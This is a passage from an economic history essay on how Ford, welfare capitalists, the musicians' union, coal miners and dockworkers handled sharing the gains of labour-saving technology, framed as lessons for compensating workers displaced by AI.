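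This explanation offers little hope to people whom a technology displaces. A trade journalist whom Raff and Summers cite calculated that in 1914 Ford made 15% more cars a day with 14% fewer workers. Workers the company no longer needed received no profit share. Demand for cheap cars soon created more jobs than the assembly line had eliminated, but that was luck rather than part of the plan. The nearest equivalent to the five-dollar day at an AI developer is the high pay of its engineers, who can leave for a rival.

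### *Dodge v. Ford*

By 1916 Ford was proposing to share the gains with car buyers as well, and two of his shareholders, John and Horace Dodge, sued. The brothers were former suppliers who now made their own cars, and they held 10% of the company. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919) records that the company had made $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911. Ford now meant to pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, cut the car's price from $440 to $360, and put the remaining profits into expansion, including a smelter on the River Rouge. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men, to spread the benefits of this industrial system".

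The trial court ordered a dividend of $19.3 million and banned both the smelter and further expansion. On appeal, the Supreme Court upheld the dividend but lifted the bans. Justice Ostrander wrote that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He said directors could choose how to pursue that end but could not replace it with another. He accepted building a hospital for employees, but not a general plan to benefit mankind at the stockholders' expense.

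The order did much less than this language suggests. Ostrander left wages, hours and prices to the directors, so Ford could keep the five-dollar day and the price cut. Because shareholders received the dividend in proportion to their holdings, about $11 million of the $19.3 million went to Ford himself.

Ford might well have won outright if he had testified that cheap cars and contented workers were good for profits, since the business judgment rule protects that kind of decision. Roe thinks Ford had commercial reasons not to, because workers, customers and antitrust officials would not have liked to hear that he was defending a monopoly. If so, Ford exaggerated his generosity, whereas a board that gives out of kindness has a legal reason to play it down. After losing, Ford bought out all the other shareholders for about $106 million, including $25 million for the Dodges, which left no one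 who could sue him for giving too much away.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the case binds companies today. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, reads it as an ordinary dispute about a majority owner who mistreated a minority. He considers the famous sentence dictum, a remark unnecessary to the court's decision. He counted a century of citations and found that judges had never made much use of the case, while law professors began citing it heavily only after 1980, when politics had turned in favour of shareholders. Bainbridge (2023), in *The Profit Motive*, replies that the case was good law in 1919 and still is.

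A Michigan ruling does not bind Delaware courts, but Roe points out that a Delaware judge took a similar view in 2010, writing that concern for other groups "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". In practice, the disagreement matters most for a board that openly says it is sacrificing profit. Most boards can avoid saying so, and the directors of a public benefit corporation have a different duty.

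### Company welfare in the 1920s

Other large employers offered pensions, housing loans, profit sharing, discounted shares, insurance and paid holidays, a practice historians call welfare capitalism. Many started their programmes during the First World War, when labour was scarce and profits were high, and dropped them in the recession that followed. *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts?* (Moriguchi, 2003) estimates from surveys of the time that 400 to 600 large establishments had comprehensive programmes in the late 1920s. These establishments employed 1.5 to 2 million production workers, or 15% to 20% of the total, and spent about 6% of their factory payroll on the programmes.

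Employers wanted loyal and productive workers, and the Encyclopedia of Chicago (2005) lists a stable workforce and the eradication of unions as the historic goals of the company welfare movement. Many companies set up employee councils, which could discuss grievances but had far less bargaining power than a union.

Eastman Kodak, the camera and film maker, had one of the best-known schemes. From 1912 it paid workers a "wage dividend". According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, this started at 2% of a worker's wages over the previous five years. Someone who had earned $1,000 a year for all five years would have received $100, and a colleague on the same salary with one year's service would have received $20. Later payments rose and fell with the dividend on Kodak's shares, according to *Benefiting the Employee* (2011), a short account of the scheme. Kodak could therefore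 pay less in a bad year without breaking its promise to workers.

Kodak's founder, George Eastman, also gave up some of his own wealth. In 1919 he returned 10,000 shares, a third of his holding, to the company so that employees could buy them at 17% of their market value. The roughly $1 million they paid went into a welfare fund run by an employees' association rather than by Eastman.

Few workers had that kind of security. Employers generally kept the right to change or end a programme, or to disqualify a particular worker. The economist John Commons observed at the time that such a promise "rested on the integrity of the company alone". Moriguchi treats these promises as implicit contracts, which last only as long as breaking them costs the company more than it saves. In a simple version, a company that would save *b* now by breaking its promise, and lose *L* in every later year through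 slack work and disputes, keeps the promise if

*b* < δ*L*/(1 − δ),

where δ is the value today of a dollar next year. If cancelling this year's bonuses would save $1 million and cost $150,000 a year from then on, a company with a δ of 0.9 puts the future losses at $1.35 million and pays the bonuses. When it fears for its survival, the future counts for less. At a δ of 0.8 the losses are worth only $0.6 million, and it cancels. For a promise to workers it has already dismissed, *L* is close to zero from the start, because they have no effort left to withhold. The company would keep such a promise only if its remaining staff or the public would punish it for not doing so.

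### After 1929

The Great Depression severely tested these promises. Ford raised its minimum wage to $7 a day in December 1929 but was paying as little as $4 by 1932. Moriguchi compared fourteen leading manufacturers, including Ford, Kodak, General Electric and General Motors, and found that those hit hardest by the Depression tended to break more promises. Companies that had done more to bind themselves, for example by setting money aside in benefit funds or consulting elected employees, tended to break fewer. Where companies broke more promises, workers supported unions more and obtained explicit, enforceable contracts. Fourteen firms are too few for a statistical test, but the same pattern fits Moriguchi's comparison with Japan, where most major employers went through a milder depression and kept their commitments.

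Kodak kept its wage dividend. Its managers feared that if they changed the plan, employees would "feel that Kodak had reneged on a deal", in the words of the historian Sanford Jacoby, quoted by Moriguchi. In *Modern Manors*, a study of Kodak, the retailer Sears and the manufacturer TRW, Jacoby (1997) argues that welfare capitalism adapted to the Depression and survived it. An earlier historian, Stuart Brandes, thought that only vestiges of it remained three decades after the New Deal reforms of the 1930s. Both can be right, since Jacoby studied unusually committed companies and Brandes was describing the movement as a whole.

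The New Deal may have hastened the retreat. Its unemployment insurance and federal pensions, paid for by payroll taxes, made losing a job less frightening. Moriguchi's model implies that companies would then have to offer more to get the same loyalty, and that some would stop trying. The public benefits did not depend on long service with one firm or on a manager's opinion of the worker, and an employer could not cancel them in a bad year.

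## The record companies' fund for musicians, from 1942

In 1943 and 1944 American record companies agreed to pay a royalty on their records into a fund that hired musicians to play live. Most of those musicians had never worked for a record company. But they belonged to the same union as the studio players the companies needed, and those players refused to record until the companies agreed to pay.

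### How recorded music replaced live musicians

Silent films needed live music, and by 1926 American cinemas employed 22,000 musicians, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953). They made up nearly a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada. That year Warner Brothers introduced a system for synchronising film with recorded sound. A 15-piece orchestra cost a cinema $46,800 a year in wages, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000 to install. Cinemas still employed more than 19,000 musicians in 1929, but fewer than 14,000 a year later, and the number then settled at around 5,000.

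Sound films created only about 200 new jobs for musicians. The jobs paid $500 a week, and hundreds of players travelled to Los Angeles hoping to get one. The union could do little for the rest, because cinemas with sound equipment could stay open during a strike. It spent nearly $1 million on a campaign against "canned music", and three million people signed coupons in support, but the campaign only slightly slowed the loss of jobs.

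Radio stations increasingly played records too. Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry* cites a 1937 union complaint that barely a tenth of the country's 600 commercial stations employed any musicians. A 1942 government survey found that more than half of musical programming used recordings. The number of jobs lost to recordings is harder to estimate, since many stations were too small to have hired an orchestra anyway.

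James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, had argued for years that musicians differed from other displaced workers because they made the product that replaced them. This gave them a moral argument for compensation. It also gave them bargaining power because, although cinemas no longer needed musicians, record companies could not make new instrumental records without them.

### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

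The union's members stopped recording on August 1, 1942. Petrillo didn't name his terms until February 1943, when he asked the companies to pay a fee on every record into a union-run fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund for people they had never employed.

The public mostly sided against the union, and 73% of respondents in a Gallup poll wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo. The Justice Department tried to end the ban under antitrust law but failed because the courts considered the ban a labour dispute. At first, the ban did the companies little harm. They had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac, which was used to make records, limited how many they could press.

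But the stockpiles contained no new songs. In one week of April 1943 the trade magazine Billboard had no new records to list. Decca, which made about a quarter of American records, gave in that September, and many smaller companies soon followed. RCA Victor and Columbia, which were affiliated with the radio networks NBC and CBS, held out for another 14 months. According to both Leiter and a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), the two companies feared that the union would demand similar royalties from broadcasters. Decca had no such affiliation, and by settling first it could record new hits while two large rivals could not.

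The government tried again through the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes. A panel voted 2–1 against the union, as Time's *Offbeat* reported, and in March 1944 it recommended sending the musicians back to work without a royalty. In June the full board ordered them back to work but told the companies to negotiate payments to a welfare fund. The union refused to return without a signed contract. In October President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, and Petrillo refused. Roosevelt had said he would not seize the industry, because the dispute was not unduly impeding the war effort.

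Competition ended the ban a month later. More shellac had become available, Decca was recording almost all the new tunes, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had left RCA Victor for Decca so he could record. RCA Victor and Columbia signed in November 1944 rather than risk losing more artists.

The royalty ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (0.7% of the price) to five cents on a two-dollar record (2.5%). The fund's own history gives 2.5% as the general rate, but that was the maximum. About 600 companies eventually signed similar contracts, which largely solved the free-rider problem.

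Radio stations paid nothing extra, although Petrillo had said they were his real target. They bought only about 1% of records and could play each one as often as they liked. A station that bought a 35-cent record and played it every day for a year added a quarter of a cent to the fund.

The union collected about $4.5 million for its Recording and Transcription Fund under these contracts, and spent nearly all of it between 1947 and 1949. It divided the money among its local branches, mostly in proportion to their membership. The branches put on nearly 19,000 free performances in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals. Some members complained that branches gave the work to favourites instead of the unemployed.

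An AI developer's engineers could in principle demand a similar fund for the people their products displace, but the two groups share no union. The musicians' union could also expel anyone who broke the ban, and an expelled musician would have lost most of their live work as well.

### How Taft-Hartley led to an independent trustee

Many members of Congress objected to employers paying money directly to unions, and the objections grew after the coal miners' union won a welfare fund of its own. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it a crime for an employer to pay a representative of its employees. The act exempted welfare funds that employers and unions controlled equally, but these could benefit only the contributing companies' employees and their families. Petrillo worried that such a fund could help only the musicians who made the records, though Leiter thought a Supreme Court ruling on the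 meaning of "employee" had solved this problem.

The record companies stopped paying at the end of 1947, and the musicians stopped recording the next day. Petrillo announced that they would never record again. Wald explains that the new law prevented the union from demanding the old payments but could not make the musicians work. This time the large companies had stockpiled enough recordings to last for years. Foreign records and secret recording sessions also weakened the ban, so the union had reasons to compromise.

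The two sides agreed on a trust, a fund whose manager, the trustee, must follow written rules about who benefits. The companies insisted on approval from their own lawyers, the Justice Department and a leading Republican. Senator Robert Taft, one of the law's main authors, approved the plan the day he received it. Recording resumed on December 14, 1948.

The new Music Performance Trust Fund, whose legal beneficiary was the public, received between 1% and 2.5% of the price of each record. The companies chose the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had once negotiated against the union on behalf of radio stations. The Secretary of Labor would appoint his successors. Rosenbaum had to spend the money on free public concerts and pay union rates, but he could hire non-union musicians.

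The union gave up control of the money but kept its power to enforce the payments. It could inspect a company's books, and if the company stopped paying the trustee, it could suspend the labour agreement under which its members recorded. This made the royalty much more reliable than the welfare promises that employers broke in the 1930s, since the union would notice if the money stopped and the companies would need musicians again the next year.

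Shareholders of four record companies sued, arguing that the trustee, Rosenbaum, was really a representative of the union. In 1959 a federal judge, Gignoux, ruled that he was not. Rosenbaum had asked the Red Cross, Rotary clubs and others to suggest concerts, but none would take on the work, so he relied on suggestions from the union's branches. But he could reject them, and he sent a cheque directly to each player. By the time of the ruling, the companies had paid in more than $23 million over ten years, and Rosenbaum had made over 1.35 million payments to musicians for more than 147,000 performances. Administration had cost $1.3 million.

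### The Los Angeles revolt

The studio musicians whose refusal to work had won the royalty had no special claim on the money. *For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), published by an association of recording musicians, tells their side of the story. In 1954 the record companies agreed to raise the standard fee of $41.25 for a three-hour session by 10%, and Petrillo sent the entire increase to the trust fund. In 1955 he also redirected a $25 payment that film musicians had received when a studio sold one of their films to television. According to one estimate, this cost Los Angeles musicians $2.5 million in nine months.

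This makes it hard to say how much the companies themselves gave up. A company that has agreed to spend another $4 on each musician's session may not care whether the money goes to the musician or to a fund. At least part of the companies' contribution in those years was a transfer from busy musicians to less busy ones.

From 1951 Petrillo also wanted producers of filmed television shows to pay the fund 5% of a show's budget if they hired union musicians. On a $50,000 show this came to $2,500, as much as 60 players earned for a standard record session. Most producers avoided the charge by using music recorded abroad, and by 1955 four-fifths of filmed shows used it. The fund's income from television films fell from more than $700,000 in 1953 to $39,100 in 1957, according to Variety (1958). Lawsuits by the musicians had also interrupted payments by then, so avoidance may not explain the whole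 drop. But the charge clearly discouraged producers from hiring the people it was supposed to help. The royalty on records was much smaller, and record sales more than doubled between 1948 and 1957 despite it.

In February 1956 about 2,800 members of the Los Angeles branch met and replaced its president with Cecil Read, a studio trumpeter. The national union expelled Read and some of his supporters. They responded with four lawsuits, which settled for about $3.5 million. In 1958 they founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America, which won the right to represent film-studio musicians by 580 votes to 484. Petrillo had already announced his retirement. The Guild dissolved after his successor agreed in 1961 to seek half of the record royalty for the musicians who played on the records.

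The rebels had accused Petrillo of using the trust as a "political slush fund" to buy the loyalty of small branches. Gignoux found no evidence that the union controlled the trustee. But the money went to hundreds of areas across the continent, and according to Burlingame, many of the union's members there were dentists, shopkeepers and machinists who played only occasionally. They greatly outnumbered the full-time studio musicians and kept Petrillo in office. A cinema violinist who lost her job in 1930 and became a shop assistant would have received nothing unless she still played in public.

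### How much the fund replaced

The fund replaced only a small part of what musicians had lost. In 1929 cinema musicians together earned almost $1 million a week, or about $52 each, so when their jobs fell from 19,000 to 5,000 they lost roughly $38 million a year in wages. The first fund spent about $1.5 million a year at its height, or 4% of that loss, even before allowing for inflation. The comparison is a little unfair to the record companies, since they had not put sound into cinemas and some musicians would have lost their jobs in the Depression anyway. But it also leaves out any work lost to radio and jukeboxes.

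Individual payments were also small, with Rosenbaum's averaging about $12. Burlingame quotes a 1956 Reader's Digest article that put the average at $11.60 for each of 179,000 beneficiaries in the previous year. The two averages are so close that the magazine probably counted payments instead of people, in which case some musicians received several. Even so, the fund provided occasional work and could not replace a weekly wage.

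The fund grew quickly in the 1950s, but it is now much smaller in real terms:

| Year | Money for musicians | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $0.9 million | $12 million |
| 1955 | $2.3 million | $28 million |
| 1959 | $6.2 million | $69 million |
| 2004 | $10 million | $17 million |
| 2025 | at least $4.9 million | at least $4.9 million |

The figures for the 1950s are the yearly allocations that Variety listed. The figure for 2004 comes from AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*, which says the money paid for 11,000 performances. The last figure follows from a statement by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2025) that its $148,000 in scholarships were less than 3% of its yearly grants. According to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the trust funded 4,728 performances in the year to April 2025, and its income was almost the same as the year before.

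Falling CD sales explain some of the decline. Local 802 AFM's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009) warned recording musicians to expect smaller cheques from the Special Payments Fund, which distributes their share of the royalties, because that fund also depended on record sales. But the music industry has since recovered, and recorded music brought in about $17.7 billion in the United States in 2024, mostly from streaming. The trust fund's grants equal about 0.03% of that, compared with allocations of between 1% and 2% of record sales in the late 1950s.

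The union's recording agreement extends to streaming, since the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026) states that it covers music for digital services as well as physical sales and downloads. Part of the difference comes from the 1961 settlement, which sent half of the royalty to recording musicians. Another likely reason is that the royalty applied only to recordings that used union members. A producer who makes a track with software or non-union players can release it without owing the fund anything, and a union strike would not stop the release.

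## Coal mines and docks: funds paid in return for accepting machines

The musicians' union had won a royalty on a technology it could not keep out of cinemas and radio stations. American coal miners and West Coast dockworkers were in a stronger position because they could obstruct new machines in their own workplaces. Their unions accepted the machines, and in return employers paid into funds for pensions, medical care and lost wages. The dockworkers wrote this exchange into a contract, while in coal it was mostly an understanding between the union's president and the largest companies.

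### The royalty on coal

In 1945 the United Mine Workers of America proposed that coal companies pay 10 cents a ton towards miners' medical care, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia. The companies refused that year and again the next. The miners stopped work on April 1, 1946. *1946 Coal Strikes*, a National History Day student project, puts their number at 400,000.

Coal supplied about half of the country's energy. Railways, steelworks, power stations and household furnaces burned it, and few of them could switch quickly to another fuel. President Truman ordered his interior secretary, Julius Krug, to seize the mines, but the miners still would not work. On May 29 Krug signed an agreement with the union's president, John L. Lewis. It created a welfare and retirement fund under three trustees, financed by a royalty of 5 cents a ton.

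So the government made the first promise on behalf of companies that had twice refused to. The owners got their mines back in 1947 and renewed the royalty at 10 cents, since dropping it would have meant another strike. It rose to 20 cents in 1948. When the contract lapsed in 1949, many companies stopped paying, the fund suspended most of its benefits, and a series of strikes followed. A settlement in March 1950 raised the royalty to 30 cents and sent 370,000 strikers back to work, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Signature By Union And Owners*. Time reported that the northern companies agreed to another 10 cents in 1952, seven hours before a strike was due to begin. The royalty then stayed at 40 cents until 1971.

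### Why Lewis accepted the machines

Since the 1920s Lewis had argued that the industry had too many mines and miners, and that it was better to have fewer miners on good wages than many in poverty. High wages would force companies to buy machines or close.

The 1952 contract raised basic pay to $18.25 a day. A mine that produced 7 tons a day for each worker, about the national average in 1950, would spend $2.61 a ton on basic wages. With machines that raised output to 13 tons, roughly the average in 1960, it would spend $1.40. The saving of about $1.20 a ton was three times the 40-cent royalty. The royalty did not discourage mechanisation, because a mine owed the same amount per ton whether it loaded the coal by machine or by hand.

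Owners of small mines who could not afford the machines suspected that the union and the large operators were conspiring against them. *Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a Supreme Court opinion by Justice White, concerned a small company that the fund's trustees had sued for about $55,000 in unpaid royalties. The company countersued, alleging that Lewis and the large operators had agreed in 1950 to drive small producers out of business. Under the alleged deal, the union would not oppose mechanisation and would help finance it, in return for higher wages and royalties at every mine, mechanised or not. In 1965 the Court sent the case back for a new trial, and the trial judge found no conspiracy. But a jury accepted a similar claim from another Kentucky company a few years later. Whether or not there was a secret agreement, the union stopped resisting machines and the large companies stopped resisting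 the fund. The industry had no national strike over a new contract between 1950 and 1971.

### How the fund grew and then ran short

The effect of a royalty on each ton follows from three identities:

fund income = royalty × tons mined

jobs = tons mined / tons per miner

fund income per working miner = royalty × tons per miner

If machines double the output of each miner and total output stays the same, half the jobs disappear. The fund's income does not change, so its income per remaining miner doubles.

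| Year | Royalty per ton | Tons mined | Miners | Most the royalty could raise | Per working miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 5 cents | 534 million | 396,000 | $27 million | $67 |
| 1950 | 30 cents | 516 million | 416,000 | $155 million | $370 |
| 1956 | 40 cents | 501 million | 228,000 | $200 million | $880 |
| 1961 | 40 cents | 403 million | 150,000 | $161 million | $1,070 |
| 1969 | 40 cents | 561 million | 125,000 | $224 million | $1,800 |

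The tonnage and employment figures are federal statistics for soft coal. The last two columns assume that every mine paid the royalty shown for a full year. The fund's actual income was lower because non-union mines owed nothing and some union mines fell behind on payments.

Between 1950 and 1956 the coal industry lost 45% of its jobs, yet the fund could have collected 29% more, because output barely fell and the union had won another 10 cents per ton. For a few years, the fund paid retired miners $100 a month and covered medical care for miners and their families. It also built ten hospitals in areas that lacked adequate ones, according to National History Day.

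Output then fell because railways had switched to diesel and households to oil and gas. By 1961 the industry mined 20% less coal than in 1956, so the royalty raised 20% less. The fund's costs did not fall, because miners who had retired during the good years were still drawing pensions. In 1960 the trustees withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and in 1961 they cut the pension to $75 a month. They also decided to give up the hospitals, which a new non-profit organisation backed by the Presbyterian Church took over in 1963 and 1964.

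Output later recovered, but inflation reduced the value of the 40-cent royalty by more than a quarter between 1952 and 1969. A royalty set as a percentage of the coal price would have helped with inflation, though not with a fall in sales.

The trustees made the shortage worse. One trustee represented the union and one represented the companies. The third, Josephine Roche, was meant to be neutral but was a close ally of Lewis, and together they could outvote the companies. The trustees kept tens of millions of dollars at a bank the union owned, in accounts that paid no interest. In 1971 a federal judge ruled that this had breached their duty to the beneficiaries.

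The fund did least for miners who lost their jobs to the machines. In the 1950s a miner generally had to be at least 60 and have worked 20 years in the mines to get a pension. A miner who lost his job at 45 got no pension, and after 1960 his family lost its medical cover within a year. The fund also did not replace the wages he had spent in local shops. West Virginia's population fell by 13% between 1950 and 1970, partly because many families left the coalfields to look for work.

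### How Congress rescued the retirees' health benefits

Contracts in the 1970s split the fund into separate pension and health plans and made each company responsible for its own retirees' medical care. When a company closed or left the industry, the remaining companies became responsible for its retirees, so their costs rose as the number of companies fell. A federal commission concluded in 1990 that retired miners had "legitimate expectations of health care benefits for life", as quoted by National History Day.

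Congress responded with the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992. It assigned retirees to former employers or related companies, which had to pay yearly premiums even if they no longer mined coal. For retirees without a surviving employer, the law drew on surplus pension money and on interest from a federal fund for cleaning up abandoned mines. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not impose the premiums on Eastern Enterprises, a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965. Congress used public money again in 2019 to save the miners' pension plan.

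Lewis had promised miners lifelong benefits and paid for them with a royalty on each year's coal. The union could enforce the royalty as long as the country needed coal from its members. It lost that power as customers turned to other fuels and to non-union mines in the West, but miners had still been promised benefits for life. If the fund had saved and invested more of the royalties in the 1950s, it would have depended less on later coal sales, though it would have had less to spend on hospitals and pensions at the time.

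### The dockworkers sell their work rules

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union won recognition from West Coast shipping companies after a general strike in 1934, but conflict continued until 1948. A separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Volkswagenwerk Aktiengesellschaft v. Federal Maritime Commission* cites a description of these years as "something like 'class warfare'". The union was powerful because it controlled the whole coast. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, points out that a shipping company could not avoid the union by using a neighbouring port, and that few goods were valuable enough to send by air.

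The dockworkers used this power to impose rules that made work easier and created more of it. A load hoisted by crane could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Dockworkers often had to unload a pallet on the dock and stack the same goods on another pallet before the cargo could go aboard. A gang had eight men in the ship's hold, and commonly four worked while the other four rested.

By 1957 the union's president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues doubted that they could defend these rules forever. Trucks and railways were taking cargo from coastal ships, and the union feared that the government might intervene. The union's leaders decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" dockworkers had in their work rules, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). In 1959 the employers paid $1.5 million for a trial year.

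The full agreement, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), followed on October 18, 1960. It let employers introduce labour-saving machines, end the repeated handling of cargo and cut the minimum number of men in the hold to four. Cargo moved by hand still needed six men to unload it or eight to load it. The old weight limit still applied only where the method of work had not changed. Employers could not use these freedoms to endanger workers or speed up any individual's work.

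In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the earlier $1.5 million, this made a fund of $29 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes what the workers received:

- Employers could not lay off fully registered dockworkers because of automation.
- If machines reduced the average dockworker's hours below 140 in four weeks, or 35 a week, the fund would make up the lost basic pay. It set aside $11 million for this.
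- A dockworker with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or retire as early as 62 and receive the same sum at $220 a month for three years.
- The fund also paid benefits to disabled workers and the families of those who died.

The wage guarantee did not apply if hours fell because trade declined, which protected employers from having to pay the most when they could least afford it.

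Both sides had ways to enforce the agreement. An arbitrator could settle disputes, and employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal strike. But the employers' payments would end in 1966, and the union could not easily bring back the old work rules once employers had adopted machines and smaller gangs. It would have to rely on its power to strike to get anything more.

The employers also had to divide the cost among themselves. Their association charged members 27.5 cents a ton on general cargo, which the Supreme Court said raised unloading costs by an average of 2.2%. It measured cars by volume instead of weight, so Volkswagen's share came to $2.35 a car, or 22.5% of the cost of unloading it. Volkswagen complained to regulators, and in 1968 the court ruled that they had been wrong to dismiss the complaint. Most of the companies that unloaded ships passed the charge on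 to the shipping lines, which were generally members of the association and did not pass it on to their own customers. So employers paid most of the charge, and because it was compulsory, none of them could leave the cost to the others.

Although each employer paid into the fund by the ton, the fund's total was fixed. The dockworkers were therefore less exposed than the miners to a collapse in trade, but they did not automatically receive more in a boom.

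### What the employers paid and what they saved

Trade did boom. Keesling's figures, from the employers' association, show the change:

| Year | Tons handled | Hours worked | Tons per hour | Payroll cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 million | 23.8 million | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1965 | 26.7 million | 24.4 million | 1.10 | $4.85 |
| 1970 | 39.5 million | 19.7 million | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 million | 12.0 million | 4.70 | $3.31 |

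In the first five years, output per hour rose by about 31%, but cargo grew so much that dockworkers worked slightly more hours than before. The wage guarantee therefore cost the fund little or nothing. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, $13 million was left over in 1966, and the union voted to share it out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time dockworkers.

Employers saved far more than they paid. Carlsson puts their savings during the first agreement at about $200 million, without explaining how it was calculated. Keesling estimates savings of nearly $4.1 billion between 1960 and 1977. He worked out how many extra hours the cargo would have taken each year at the 1960 rate, then multiplied them by that year's hourly labour cost. The same method gives about $130 million from 1961 to mid-1966, more than four times the $29 million employers had promised.

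This probably overstates what the agreement was worth, since some productivity gains would have come without it. But the estimate also leaves out the value of getting ships back to sea sooner, which Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* put at up to $2,500 a day. Payroll cost per hour rose 29% between 1960 and 1965, so the cost of handling a ton hardly fell. Much of the saving went to dockworkers through ordinary pay rises rather than the fund.

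The negotiators could not have known how large the savings would become. Bridgman, citing economist Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), notes that the 1960 talks did not cover containers, the standard metal boxes that later transformed the docks. If the union had asked for a share of future savings instead of a fixed sum, it would have collected much more.

### Dockworkers outside the agreement

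The benefits went only to fully registered workers, known as A men. Below them were B men, who had regular work but got the jobs the A men did not want, and casual workers, whom employers hired by the day. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, complains that the fund's income came from cargo all the men handled, while B men, casuals and anyone who became a full union member after 1960 received nothing. B men paid union dues but could not vote on the contract. Weir was a bitter opponent of Bridges, but the official eligibility rules support his main point. The retirement payment, for example, required 25 years' service, including nine consecutive years of full registration.

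Many A men were also unhappy. The 1966 agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and the employers' contribution to $6.9 million a year, but dropped the wage guarantee. According to Weir, 42% of voters opposed it, and it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. It passed with the help of San Francisco, where retired members could vote.

The job losses fell mainly on people who might have become dockworkers. The coast's contracts covered about 18,000 workers in 1958 and 13,000 in 1973. Employers reduced the workforce mainly by not replacing people who left. This spared existing workers, but a young man who never got a job on the docks had no claim on the fund. Like the mining towns, San Francisco lost work. Its piers lacked the space for containers, so most of the work moved across the bay to Oakland.

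### Containers and guaranteed incomes

As containers spread, the West Coast union went on strike in July 1971, and this strike, rather than the 1960 promise, brought back a wage guarantee. The union stayed out for 134 days in total, in two periods separated by a court order. *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* records that the settlement guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men half as much. Employers would pay up to $5.2 million a year towards this. They also agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports, but within months a federal judge ruled this charge illegal. Later contracts renewed the wage guarantee.

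The East Coast dockworkers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which resisted smaller gangs for longer. *Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* describes how a 1962 dispute over the 20-man gang in New York closed every port on the East and Gulf coasts. The union had already won a container royalty in 1960, when arbitrators set charges of 35 cents to $1 a ton, depending on the type of ship. From 1966, dockworkers in New York and New Jersey also had a guaranteed annual income. According to Bridgman, employers initially had to pay each enrolled worker for at least 1,400 hours a year, whether or not there was work.

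Bridgman's figures suggest that these workers kept most of the gains from containers for about a decade. Between 1966 and 1975, output per hour in New York and New Jersey rose by 136%. If ports had competed fully and passed on all the savings, labour cost per ton should have fallen by 58%. Wages per ton fell by 45% after inflation, but benefits rose so much that total labour cost per ton fell by only 14%. Customers gained little at first because shipping prices barely changed. New workers were not eligible for the guaranteed income, and labour costs began to fall faster as older workers retired.

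The container royalty still exists, mainly as a yearly bonus for dockworkers who have worked enough hours. In 2012 employers put the average at about $15,500 per eligible worker. The money goes to people who still work on the docks, not to those who would have held the lost jobs.

### Port automation since 2024

In October 2024 the East Coast dockworkers' union shut down 36 ports for three days. Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, calls this the first such stoppage of container traffic since the 1970s. The strike ended when employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. Union members approved the contract the next month. It runs until September 2030 and also gives them a larger share of the container royalties.

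The union's president, Harold Daggett, had demanded protection against any automation that would replace jobs. Rojas reports that the contract bans only cranes that need no workers. Employers can still introduce semi-automated equipment if they agree on staffing with the union. Such terms protect future dockworkers better than the 1960 fund did, because newcomers can fill the jobs that remain. They also prevent some of the savings that could have paid for compensation.

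West Coast employers have more freedom to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote to the Port of Los Angeles that recent contracts with the union allowed automation. But a few workers can still have a great deal of leverage there. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that they make up about 2% of the workforce but control the terminal gates, and that employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the ports' cargo. The two sides reached a tentative deal on November 21, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

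## Company giving under political pressure in the United States and China

Most people who lose their jobs to AI will lack the power of miners and dockworkers to stop work, so pressure on AI developers to share their profits is more likely to come from voters and officials. American companies appear to direct a small part of their ordinary charity to the districts and favourite causes of members of Congress who are useful to them. In China, Tencent and Alibaba each pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15.5 billion) in 2021, during a government campaign against their industry.

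### What American companies normally give

American companies gave $43.7 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), which summarizes the best-known annual estimate of American philanthropy. That is about $330 per American household. It is also around 7% of all charitable giving, a share that Fortune (2026) calls a record. Corporate giving has grown by almost 30% since 2020, after inflation.

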